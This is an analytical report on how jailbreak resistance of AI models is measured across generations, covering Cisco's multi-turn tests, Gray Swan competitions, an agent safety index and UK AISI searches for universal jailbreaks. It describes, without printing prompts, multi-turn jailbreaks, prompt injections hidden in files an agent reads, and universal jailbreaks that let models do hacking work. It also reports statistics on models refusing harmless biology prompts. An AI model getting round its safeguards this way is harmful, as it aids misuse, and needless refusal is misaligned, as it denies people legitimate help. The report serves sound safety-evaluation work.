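Changing the reasoning setting moved Grok's jailbreak success rate by 45 percentage points, about nine times the largest rise between generations in the same study. If a tester runs an old model without reasoning and its successor with reasoning, safety training could appear to have improved greatly even if the developer changed nothing else. Cisco's list of models gives the reasoning setting only for Grok.

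### Four pairs of successive models

Each pair below went through the same test on the same prompt banks. The last two columns give the standard error of the change, the typical size of the error from chance alone. One is calculated as if every attack were independent, and the other allows for clustering.

| Older and newer model | Older | Newer | Change (points) | Standard error, independent | Standard error, clustered |
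|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 | 11.16% | 16.20% | +5.04 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 | 12.97% | 13.36% | +0.39 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 23.50% | 24.68% | +1.18 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Nova Lite, Nova 2 Lite | 28.87% | 7.89% | −20.98 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The rise for Opus is the interesting case, because it would mean that Anthropic's largest model in this test got worse. At about 466 attacks per model, it amounts to roughly 75 successful attacks in place of 52. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

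√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

With p₁ at 0.1116, p₂ at 0.1620 and both sample sizes at about 466, the standard error of the difference is 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. A change is conventionally called significant if it is more than about twice its standard error. The rise of 5.04 points is just above that threshold, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 9.4 points.

But the attacks are not independent. They come in groups of about 4.8, and a model that gives way on a topic under one strategy will probably do so more often under another. The second attack on a topic then adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by

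1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within it. Cisco doesn't publish ρ. If it is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3.8 × 0.3 = 2.14, as if Cisco had run about 218 independent attacks per model instead of 466. The standard error grows by the square root of 2.14, to about 3.3 points. The 95% interval now runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 11.5, so the data no longer show clearly that Opus got worse.

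The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but any correlation above about 0.08 would bring the rise below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some correlation is very likely, because success rates by category, pooled over all 15 models, ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder. Opus also has the largest rise of four pairs. Even if nothing had changed in any of them, the chance of at least one passing the test by luck would be almost one in five.

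The true standard error may be less than 3.3 points, because both Opus models faced the same categories. If both are weak on the same topics, part of the variation between topics cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. Cisco could settle this by publishing the outcomes for each category and strategy side by side. The single-turn rate for Opus also rose from 2.19% to about 3.6%, or from roughly 44 successful prompts to 72, which suggests a slight weakening. A small decline in resistance therefore seems somewhat more likely than not, but the evidence is weak. Cisco would need about 1,600 attacks per model, more than three times as many as it ran, to detect a five-point rise reliably with this much clustering.

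Chance can't explain the fall in Amazon's multi-turn rate, which is almost six times its clustered standard error. Even in the worst case, where all the attacks in a group always have the same outcome, the standard error would be 5.4 points and the fall nearly four times that. The single-turn rate also dropped, from 63.61% to 34.05%. The cause could be better training or a filter at the provider, and Cisco's test can't distinguish them.

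The changes for Sonnet and GPT-5 are well within sampling error, but resistance may still have changed. Allowing for clustering, the interval for GPT-5 runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 9, so the tests could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

Single-turn tests alone could also mislead someone about progress between OpenAI's two models. The single-turn attack success rate fell by about two fifths, from 4.74% to 2.74%, while the multi-turn rate did not visibly change. The single-turn drop, from about 95 successful prompts to 55, is more than three times its standard error if the prompts are independent.

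These pairs are consistent with little change at Anthropic and OpenAI and a large improvement at Amazon. The success rate against Nova Lite was well above the rates for the Claude models, and the rate against Nova 2 Lite was below them. Amazon therefore caught up with a developer that was already more resistant, so the pairs don't show developers diverging. The study has no older models from xAI and Google, the two developers with the highest rates, for which evidence of a trend would be most useful. The Anthropic and OpenAI pairs are also minor updates, from which less change would be expected, whereas Nova 2 Lite starts a new numbered generation. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, success rates against OpenAI's models fell much further between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

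### The earlier test of open-weight models

Cisco had run a similar test six months earlier on eight open-weight models. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent each model 1,024 single-turn prompts, then ran automated conversations, usually of five to ten turns, that combined 96 harmful goals with five strategies. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

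| Model | Developer | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% |

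Chang and colleagues summarise the rise in success rates from single-turn to multi-turn attacks as two- to tenfold, but their table shows a range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. They also report 499 conversations "across all models", which would be about 62 for each. The figure is more likely 499 for each model, because no whole number of successes out of 62 gives the reported rate of 86.18%, and 96 goals with five strategies make 480 conversations.

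The average multi-turn rate was 64% in this study and 28% in the May study. Given the protocols, this gap can't establish rapid progress and only weakly supports the claim that closed models are safer. No model appears in both studies, and the bank of single-turn prompts grew from 1,024 to 2,006. Cisco doesn't say whether GPT-3.5 Turbo was still the attacker and judge in May, and a different judge alone could shift every rate. Both studies used the same five strategies and apparently the same 96 topics, so a very large difference, such as the one between Mistral Large 2 and the Claude models, probably reflects a real difference in resistance, but smaller ones could easily come from the protocol.

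The earlier study also doesn't contain a pair of successive models. Both studies include Google and OpenAI models, but Gemma 3 1B is a very small model meant for modest hardware, not a predecessor of Gemini 3 Pro, and the GPT-OSS models are a separate line from GPT-5.

Two of the eight models were also in Young's replication of Tempest, where attacks succeeded much more often. The success rate was 78% against GPT-OSS 20B, compared with 40% in Cisco's test, and 99% against DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 80%. DeepSeek V3.1 was more vulnerable in both tests, which offers some support for the rankings, but the success rates clearly depend on the test.

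Cisco's explanation of the differences between developers is less convincing. Chang and colleagues attribute the small gap between Gemma's single-turn and multi-turn rates to Google's emphasis on safety, and the large gaps of Llama and Qwen to a focus on capability. But Gemma 3 1B is by far the smallest model in the group, and it may have lacked the ability to produce usable harmful answers over a long conversation. In Young's test, the larger Gemma 3 12B was jailbroken on every request. In the May study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the widest gap of the 15 models. Cisco nevertheless wrote in its summary that developers that emphasise safety had narrower gaps in both studies.

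### Cisco's leaderboard as a longer series

The leaderboard could eventually test the trend better than these four pairs. It covers more than 100 models, including Claude models from Claude 3 to Opus 4.8, OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Grok models from Grok 3 to Grok 4.5. The Grok models would fill the gap for xAI, but Gemini 3 Pro is still the only closed Google model listed.

The leaderboard's headline score is less useful than the separate multi-turn rates for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, because it gives equal weight to single-turn and multi-turn resistance. On the May results, Gemini 3 Pro would score 54%, which the leaderboard rates "Fair", although nearly three quarters of multi-turn attacks against it succeeded. GPT-5.4 would score slightly higher than GPT-5.2, entirely because of its single-turn results.

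Comparing models across the series also requires Cisco to keep the attacker and judge fixed, but Sambamoorthy and colleagues say they will keep refining the method. Narcisi (2026) reports in *Cisco Puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* that in November 2026 Cisco gave its commercial testing product a much stronger attacker, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If Cisco uses Mythos for the leaderboard too, success rates could rise for new models even if they are no weaker than the old ones, unless Cisco retests the old ones with Mythos.

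## Public trackers that test each new release: Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis

The value of Cisco's series depends on how good its fixed attacker is. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, builds tests from the attacks of people who compete for prize money, and runs those tests on new models as they come out. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models, and the company has tested 54 models on chemical and biological weapons. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched a broader safety index in December 2026. Both could eventually show trends that one-off studies can't, but their headline scores don't separate multi-turn attacks from single-message ones.

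### From competitions to private tests

Gray Swan opened the Arena, its competition platform, in September 2024. In the 19 competitions since then, participants have held 8.5 million conversations with 147 models, and Gray Swan has paid them more than $1 million. The models are anonymous during each competition. A participant scores a "break" by getting a model to do something the rules forbid. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

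The competitions supply attacks for the company's 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks and keep the items private to keep them out of training data. This is an advantage over public lists such as HarmBench, which any developer can study.

In a competition, people adapt their attacks to the model, but the people, rules and models change every time, which makes generations hard to compare. A benchmark solves this by giving every model the same test, but stored attacks can't adapt. A Gray Swan co-founder warns in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that static tests without adaptive attacks give a "false sense of security". The warning also applies to Gray Swan's own benchmarks, to the extent that they replay stored attacks. Replaying would weaken multi-turn attacks most, because the later messages in a stored conversation respond to what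 a different model wrote.

### The chemical and biological scores

Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards resist jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Both include single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the model. The newest results come from November 2026:

| Model | Developer | Date | Chemical | Biological |
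|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 17 November | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 18 November | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These three results can't show a trend, because Astra and Sol belong to the same release and Google has only one model in the table. Measuring change between generations would mean comparing Astra with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, or Neon with a model from the Gemini 3 line, on an unchanged version of each test.

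The gap between the two developers is probably real. If the attacks were independent, about 150 attacks per model would be enough to distinguish 1.4% from 5.7%. Distinguishing Astra's 1.4% from Sol's 2.3% would take about 1,800 per model. But a gap in one month's results doesn't show that the developers are diverging.

The combined score is a more serious problem for studying multi-turn attacks, because it can hide a rise in their success rate. Suppose a test has equal numbers of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Against an old model, 2% of the single-turn attacks and 10% of the multi-turn attacks succeed. Against its successor, the rates are 0% and 12%. Both models would score 6%, although the newer one is more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. Cisco's results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came close to this pattern. The tracker's combined scores are therefore evidence about jailbreak resistance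 in general, but only indirect evidence about resistance to multi-turn attacks.

The scores also reflect only one attempt. By the simple retry formula, Astra's 2.9% on biology would become about 25% after ten attempts. That estimate is too high to the extent that some requests are harder than others.

That overstatement can be large, as a test by a different organisation shows. This organisation, also called Arena, ranks models by users' votes. In December 2026 it published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models working as agents, which can use tools and take actions. It gave each model 735 harmful requests from real users' conversations, five times each. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average, but complied at least once in five runs with 28.8% of requests. The simple retry formula would give 56%. For the weakest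 model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the corresponding figures were 44.2% and 68.3%, and the formula would give 95%. Models evidently kept refusing some requests and readily complied with others. Nobody followed up on the refusals, so these figures measure only the effect of repetition.

### Successive models in the 2025 competition

A competition in March and April 2025 allows a closer comparison of successive models from the same developers. Gray Swan (2025) counted about 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million chats with 22 models. The UK AI Security Institute helped fund the event and calibrate the automated judge, and it reviewed participants' appeals by hand.

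Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 specified ways. Some attacks went through the chat, and others were indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in something the agent will read, such as a log file. Some rules covered secrets or dangerous actions, but others were as mild as not doing all of a student's homework. The results therefore measure how well agents obey rules in general more than whether they help with weapons.

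Gray Swan divided the number of breaks by the number of chats, which gave rates from 1.47% to 6.49%. Three pairs of models are close enough to count as successive generations. The standard errors below assume all chats were independent.

| Older and newer model | Older | Newer | Change (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.85% | 1.61% | −0.24 | 0.06 |
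| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 preview | 2.41% | 2.58% | +0.17 | 0.07 |
| o1, o3 | 2.56% | 2.50% | −0.06 | 0.14 |

With about 100,000 chats for most of these models, even tiny changes look significant, but that assumes the chats are independent, which is very generous here. The two Claude models averaged more than 2,000 chats for each of the 44 behaviours. By the formula for clustered data, a correlation of less than 0.002 between chats about the same behaviour would make the fall for Claude insignificant by the usual threshold. Some of that correlation cancels out because both models faced the same behaviours. Still, the table is best read as showing little or no change at either developer, at least between models released within about a year of each other.

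Reasoning also made much less difference than it did in Cisco's test of Grok. Turning it on lowered the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 1.61% to 1.47%. OpenAI's o3-mini had a higher rate at high reasoning effort (4.75%) than at the standard setting (4.23%). The large effects of reasoning in Cisco's study and Young's replication may not carry over to human attackers or agents.

Rates of 2% understate how vulnerable the models were. Participants climbed the ranking by breaking each model on each behaviour, and repeating a break earned no further credit. The top five all finished with 924 breaks, which was presumably the maximum available because it equals 42 times 22 (and also 44 times 21). The best attackers therefore appear to have broken nearly every model on nearly every behaviour. Measured per request rather than per chat, their success rate would be close to 100% for all 22 models.

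The rate per chat is more useful as a rough measure of how long an attacker has to keep trying. Participants needed about 68 chats per break on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning and about 15 on Llama 3.3 70B. These figures average over beginners and experts.

The choice of attacks affects the success rate at least as much as the choice of denominator does. Gray Swan noted that attacks designed for one model often worked on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the academic paper about the competition, describes a benchmark built from the attacks participants submitted. Those attacks had a success rate near 100% against every agent tested in the benchmark, compared with a few percent for the same attackers and models in the competition.

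### November 2026

The newest competition, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 with 24 models. Gray Swan reports per-attempt break rates ranging from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

These figures may not be comparable with those of 2025, because the definition of an attempt seems to have changed. The 2025 rates were per chat, while the tracker now describes attempts as "user messages". This change alone could account for the best models' drop from about 1.5% to 0.3%, since a rate of 1.5% per chat is the same as 0.3% per message if a typical chat has five messages.

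In 2025 the most vulnerable model's break rate was about four times that of the most resistant one, and in November 2026 it was 38 times as high. A change of denominator affects all models, so by itself it shouldn't alter this ratio much. The increase may mean that models are diverging in their resistance, but the two contests had different tasks and different models, and the ratio depends heavily on which weak models entered. Showing divergence more convincingly would require several developers to have models in both contests, on similar tasks.

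Alongside the November result, Gray Swan reports larger totals without naming the competition they come from. Of 4,508 participants, 1,179 achieved a break, and there were 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. These totals can't cover all 19 competitions, which involved 147 models and 8.5 million non-empty conversations. They don't match the November result either, since Hazard Hunt ranked 24 models. They may come from several rounds of the same contest, or from one round that included two unranked models. Until Gray Swan identifies the source, the overall break rate of 2.8% can't be treated as the November result.

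Other competitions don't fill the gap in the series between 2025 and 2026, because they tested different things. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists contests on images, deception in a model's reasoning, and indirect prompt injection. In the indirect prompt injection contest, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. They were trying to hijack agents, not to talk a model into giving forbidden help. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a joint analysis of the contest's data with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several developers.

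Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says developers have made their models substantially more robust since the first competition. He told Kahn that participants in that competition often broke Chinese open models within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours but were usually broken within about a day. *State of Jailbreaks*, another talk published by FAR.AI, attributes such gains in robustness to effort and investment, not greater capability.

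Fredrikson has watched more of these attacks than almost anyone, so this opinion deserves some weight. But Fredrikson also says that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots, and that fewer people are now able and willing to try it. If skilled attackers leave, break rates can fall without any change in the models.

### Prizes, sponsors and customers

Prize money buys effort that a university could rarely afford, but it also affects what participants do. Gray Swan has paid participants for being first to break a model on a given behaviour, for the number of different breaks, and for first-time success. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises that participants have an incentive to find new attacks rather than repeat known ones. These incentives are better suited to finding weaknesses than to estimating how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Prizes have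 also grown, from $40,000 in 2024 to $171,800 in the 2025 agent competition and $300,000 in the autumn of 2026. If larger prizes attract stronger attackers, success rates could rise even if the models are no weaker than before.

Sponsorship could affect the comparison between developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund the 2025 competition, and Gray Swan gave sponsoring developers the full set of attacks so that they could measure the safeguards of their next models. Developers can presumably also train against those attacks. If Gray Swan draws benchmark items from the same competitions, sponsors' models could improve on the benchmark faster than other models without being any better against new attacks, even though the items are private. The tracker would then show a widening gap between sponsors and non-sponsors, partly because sponsors had the attacks. Ordinary ageing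 of the attack set, by contrast, would make all newer models look more robust than they are.

The companies in the ranking are also Gray Swan's customers. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* lists the services Gray Swan offers them, which include testing before release, private attacks by top Arena participants, and a form of safety training for open-weight models. Gray Swan also sells a filter for finished products, trained on attacks that work against leading models. It can benefit from low scores, which help it sell these defences, as well as from high scores, which please the model's developer.

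Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in November. On 2 December, Gray Swan added prompt-injection results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)", apparently a version with the company's own defence. Cygnet is also the name of one of the defences that Scale's human testers broke in 2024. Nothing suggests that Gray Swan has treated Nemotron unfairly, but because it appears to be testing its own defence, an outside group should repeat any comparison between the two versions.

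The tracker has a published independence policy, a way to report errors and a dated list of changes. Gray Swan also promises to publish every result. If the company keeps this promise, it is the most valuable safeguard, because a paying customer can't suppress a bad score. Gray Swan has been less strict in its competitions, where seven of the 22 models in 2025 stayed anonymous at their developers' request. Anonymity is hard to avoid when testers depend on developers for access to unreleased models. As one interviewee, Chan, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), "you have to stay on their good side."

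Gray Swan's change list also matters for the trend, because a new benchmark version can't be used to compare new models with old ones unless Gray Swan runs it on both. The prompt-injection benchmark has already reached version 2.0.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Any measure of jailbreak resistance therefore needs to be paired with the share of harmless requests that the model answers. Gray Swan's 2025 competition rewarded participants for reporting unnecessary refusals, but the tracker's chemical and biological scores cover only harmful requests.

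SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, uses a set of 542 biology prompts called BioTIER to measure whether models refuse too little or too much. Experts sorted the prompts into topics that a model should refuse to discuss with the general public and topics that it should discuss with anyone. The prompts are plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so the results show how strict a model is, not how well it resists jailbreaks.

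SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that at the end of October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts but answered only 37.3% of the harmless and borderline ones. xAI's Grok 4.7 answered about 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts, but its refusal rate on the hazardous ones fell from 88.5% to about 80% within a month. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether the ranking is based on refusals or helpfulness.

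The two goals don't always conflict, however. A week later, Opus answered 56.7% of the harmless prompts and still refused almost all the hazardous ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of hazardous prompts to refusing 74%, without a comparable drop in the harmless prompts it answered. Better filters can apparently reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. A lower jailbreak rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a developer's model refuses more harmless prompts, and checking this requires the results for both kinds of prompt.

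These shifts happened after release, so a tracker that tests each model only once, on release, would miss them. The changes at Anthropic and xAI came from blocks applied outside the model, and Gemini's refusals also changed from mild ones by the model to outright blocks by a filter. Release-day scores compare the systems as they stood on those days, and a later change like Gemini's 28-point shift could easily exceed the difference between two generations.

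Results also depend on which safeguards are active. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Versions with full safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request even without the filters. Astra's low score in the Gray Swan tracker is therefore evidence about the model's own training only if the test excluded the filters. Fredrikson says participants in the public competitions always face models with their safeguards in place.

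### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index that measures the balance between refusing and answering in a single score. The index, launched on 1 December 2026, combines versions of four public tests with the firm's own test, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including attacks on computers, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out areas such as political bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

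The score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. For illustration, suppose that refusals count for two thirds and that the mean is a simple average:

score = ⅔ × refusal rate + ⅓ × compliance rate.

A model that refuses everything would then score 67 rather than 100. This suits a business choosing a model, but it makes the index a poor measure of changes in jailbreak resistance. If an old model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, and its successor refuses 93% and answers 90%, the score rises from about 87 to 92 even though the successor helps with harmful requests more often.

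The refusal rate is therefore the better series to follow, and the adversarial component is better still, but neither would isolate multi-turn attacks. Artificial Analysis counts harmful requests refused and doesn't list a multi-turn test among the five components. Later versions might include one, since the firm plans "more sophisticated adversarial techniques", but a harder test would also lower the scores of new models relative to old ones unless the firm ran both on the new version.

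Artificial Analysis runs closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters. It does this to imitate a motivated attacker, who could leave the filters off an open model. The resulting gap between closed and open models is realistic for misuse, but it isn't evidence of whose refusal training is better.

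The index is also not fully independent of the other trackers. Gray Swan, Cisco and Scale supported the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with the index, as did NVIDIA and Microsoft, which develop models themselves.

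## Hours of expert effort in government tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, whereas a competition's break rate averages over beginners and experts. In the institute's best-known result, from December 2025, that time rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart. The institute searched each system only once and tested only biological misuse. In 2026 its experts still broke OpenAI's newest models within hours, though on requests about hacking.

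### Why the institute looks for universal jailbreaks

A single harmful reply is rarely enough to do serious damage. Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team looks for methods that keep working through harmful projects that take many exchanges with a model. OpenAI makes the same argument about hacking in the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety document published with the model. Serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and if each turn needed its own jailbreak, the model would perform worse and the attacker's costs would grow exponentially.

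Whether the growth is exponential depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a project takes 50 turns and a fresh jailbreak works 90% of the time on each. The chance of getting through all 50 without a failure is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If any failure ended the project, for example because the developer banned the account, the attacker would need almost 200 starts on average. If the attacker could retry each failed turn, they would need about 56 attempts on average to finish all 50 turns. OpenAI's argument therefore relies on monitoring and bans as well as refusals. A universal jailbreak avoids the problem in both cases, which makes it useful for long conversations even if it fits in one message.

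The institute has broken every system it has tested, so it tracks how long that takes. Davies calls this "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. The testers often know more than a real attacker would, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. For tests of its biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that they could probe others separately.

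### Ten minutes and seven hours

In the December 2025 comparison, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack to jailbreak the first system. For the second system, the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. The two attacks worked about equally well.

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't name the two systems or say whether the same developer made them, so they may not be successive generations. It credits the progress to extra layers of protection at several companies. These include training methods such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Companies have also worked harder to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

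The ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public attack. Without a public attack, the first system might also have taken hours to break. The 40-fold ratio still fairly describes what an attacker faced at the time, since real attackers can read public attacks too. But it partly depends on whether a working attack was public. If the new jailbreak leaked, the second system would also take minutes to break until its developer fixed the weakness.

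Luck matters as well. Suppose an expert has the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of searching. For two equally resistant systems, the probability that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is then

2/(1 + r).

Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, so a gap this large would arise by luck about 5% of the time. Real search times probably vary less than the formula assumes, because experienced teams start with methods that have worked before, which would make the gap stronger evidence of a real difference. But the institute had tested more than 30 systems and published this pair as an example, and picking a striking pair from a large set turns up big gaps more often than the formula implies.

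The measure also gives little information about how much harm the answers could do. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) cautions that the comparison records whether the model complied, not whether the information was accurate or usable by a novice.

At least one developer seems to have made biological misuse much harder by 2025. The comparison can't show how many others did, or whether the improvement continued.

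### Differences by domain, developer and access

Davies gives two more comparisons, in which the differences are as large as many between generations. The last column of the table shows the result of the formula above for each pair of times.

| Comparison | Shorter search | Longer search | Chance of such a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 5% |
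| One model, other harms against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 6% |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 18% |

The comparison by domain is the most informative because both searches used the same model. Its developer had evidently concentrated on biology. The institute says safeguards in other domains lag because some monitoring models cover only one category of request, and because categories with few legitimate uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary users. Coverage can be patchy even within a category, and the institute found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

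Differences in how heavily each subject is defended can reconcile reports that seem to conflict. Davies describes models that look very robust in a developer's system card, but people soon post harmful output from them on social media. Both observations can be correct if the card concerns biology and the posts concern something less heavily defended. For the same reason, a benchmark as broad as Cisco's could show no change while the hours experts need to break the biology safeguards multiply.

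The difference between developers is less certain, since luck alone could produce a tenfold gap fairly often. But the institute reports that some very recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. It attributes most of this variation to how much a company spends on building and testing defences, and to which of its systems get the most advanced ones. Two models from the same developer can therefore differ because only one has the most advanced defences.

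A model's vulnerability also depends on how people access it. Davies reports much less progress on open-weight models, and *State of Jailbreaks* rates them 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. A closed model can become more vulnerable if its developer lets customers fine-tune it or offers an interface without some of the filters.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish its trends report regularly, but as of late November 2026 its list of posts didn't include a second edition. The later results on universal jailbreaks come from OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI chose the wording, although neither result is favorable to the company.

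For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI reports that the institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn settings where the model worked as an agent. This is one of the few effort measurements that explicitly covers multi-turn use. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version of the safeguards than customers received.

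The earlier seven-hour figure was for biology, so it isn't directly comparable with the six-hour one. Davies's example of a model that took 10 minutes outside biology is perhaps a better baseline, and six hours would be a big improvement on that. An improvement would fit OpenAI's account of adding and adjusting safeguards against hacking over its previous three releases. But Davies doesn't say which other harms the 10-minute search covered or which developer made the model, so the improvement is a guess.

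The institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, during which OpenAI tried to fix the reported weaknesses. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, which matters because a jailbreak that confuses the model may get it to comply but do poor work. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

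The testers of GPT-5.6 could see the monitoring model's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 doesn't describe the institute's access in the same detail. If the testers saw more of GPT-5.6's safeguards, similar search times could hide an improvement. "Often within hours" is also too vague to compare with six hours. These two tests are closer to a comparison of generations than the December 2025 pair, because they share a developer, domain and testing organisation, but they don't show a clear change in either direction.

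Tests of GPT-5.6 show how much the result depends on who is searching for weaknesses. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one NVIDIA A100 chip running automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Against the initial safeguards, the best attack it found let the model solve 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure for that attack fell to 0%. The institute's experts still broke the system in every round.

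Attackers have improved too. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress during the team's first two years, the testers responded with more sophisticated attacks. An hour of expert work therefore probably achieves more in 2026 than it did in 2024. If so, a constant number of hours would mean that safeguards had improved as fast as attackers, and the raw figures would understate defenders' progress. But people who might misuse these models can presumably learn the new techniques too, so the raw figures may still be the right ones for forecasting misuse.

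### Whether more capable models resist better by themselves

Some people in the field expected jailbreaks to gradually disappear as models became more intelligent, because a smarter model would recognise what the user really wanted. If this were right, every developer's safeguards would improve as its models became more intelligent. If resistance instead takes deliberate investment, models from developers that don't invest will stay vulnerable, and the gap between them and other models could widen.

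The UK AI Security Institute tested whether more capable models are more robust, using data from the 2025 agent competition it ran with Gray Swan. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of a selection of attacks from the competition. The R² was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), so differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies describes the trend as positive, but far too slight to explain a 40-fold change.

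The correlation is uncertain. If the comparison covers all 22 models in the competition, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.65. Davies also calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability, and errors in measuring either quantity pull a correlation towards zero. Another bias pushes it up, because the developers that can afford the most capable models can also afford the best safeguards. Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that capability itself was responsible.

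In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined standard tests into a single score for general capability and compared it with models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores closely tracked capability, so a developer could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. They called this "safetywashing". The models they analysed are several generations old, but the method is still a useful check on any new measure of jailbreak resistance. Based on the institute's figures, resistance to human attackers doesn't seem to be just a proxy for capability.

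The GPT-5.6 family offers a newer comparison that removes some of the differences between developers. Sol is the most capable of the three models, while Terra and Luna are smaller and faster. OpenAI measured how often each gave an acceptable response to difficult requests:

| Type of request | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe risk | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Biology, legitimate and harmful uses | 91.1% | 91.1% | 92.6% |
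| Hacking, from real traffic | 98.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
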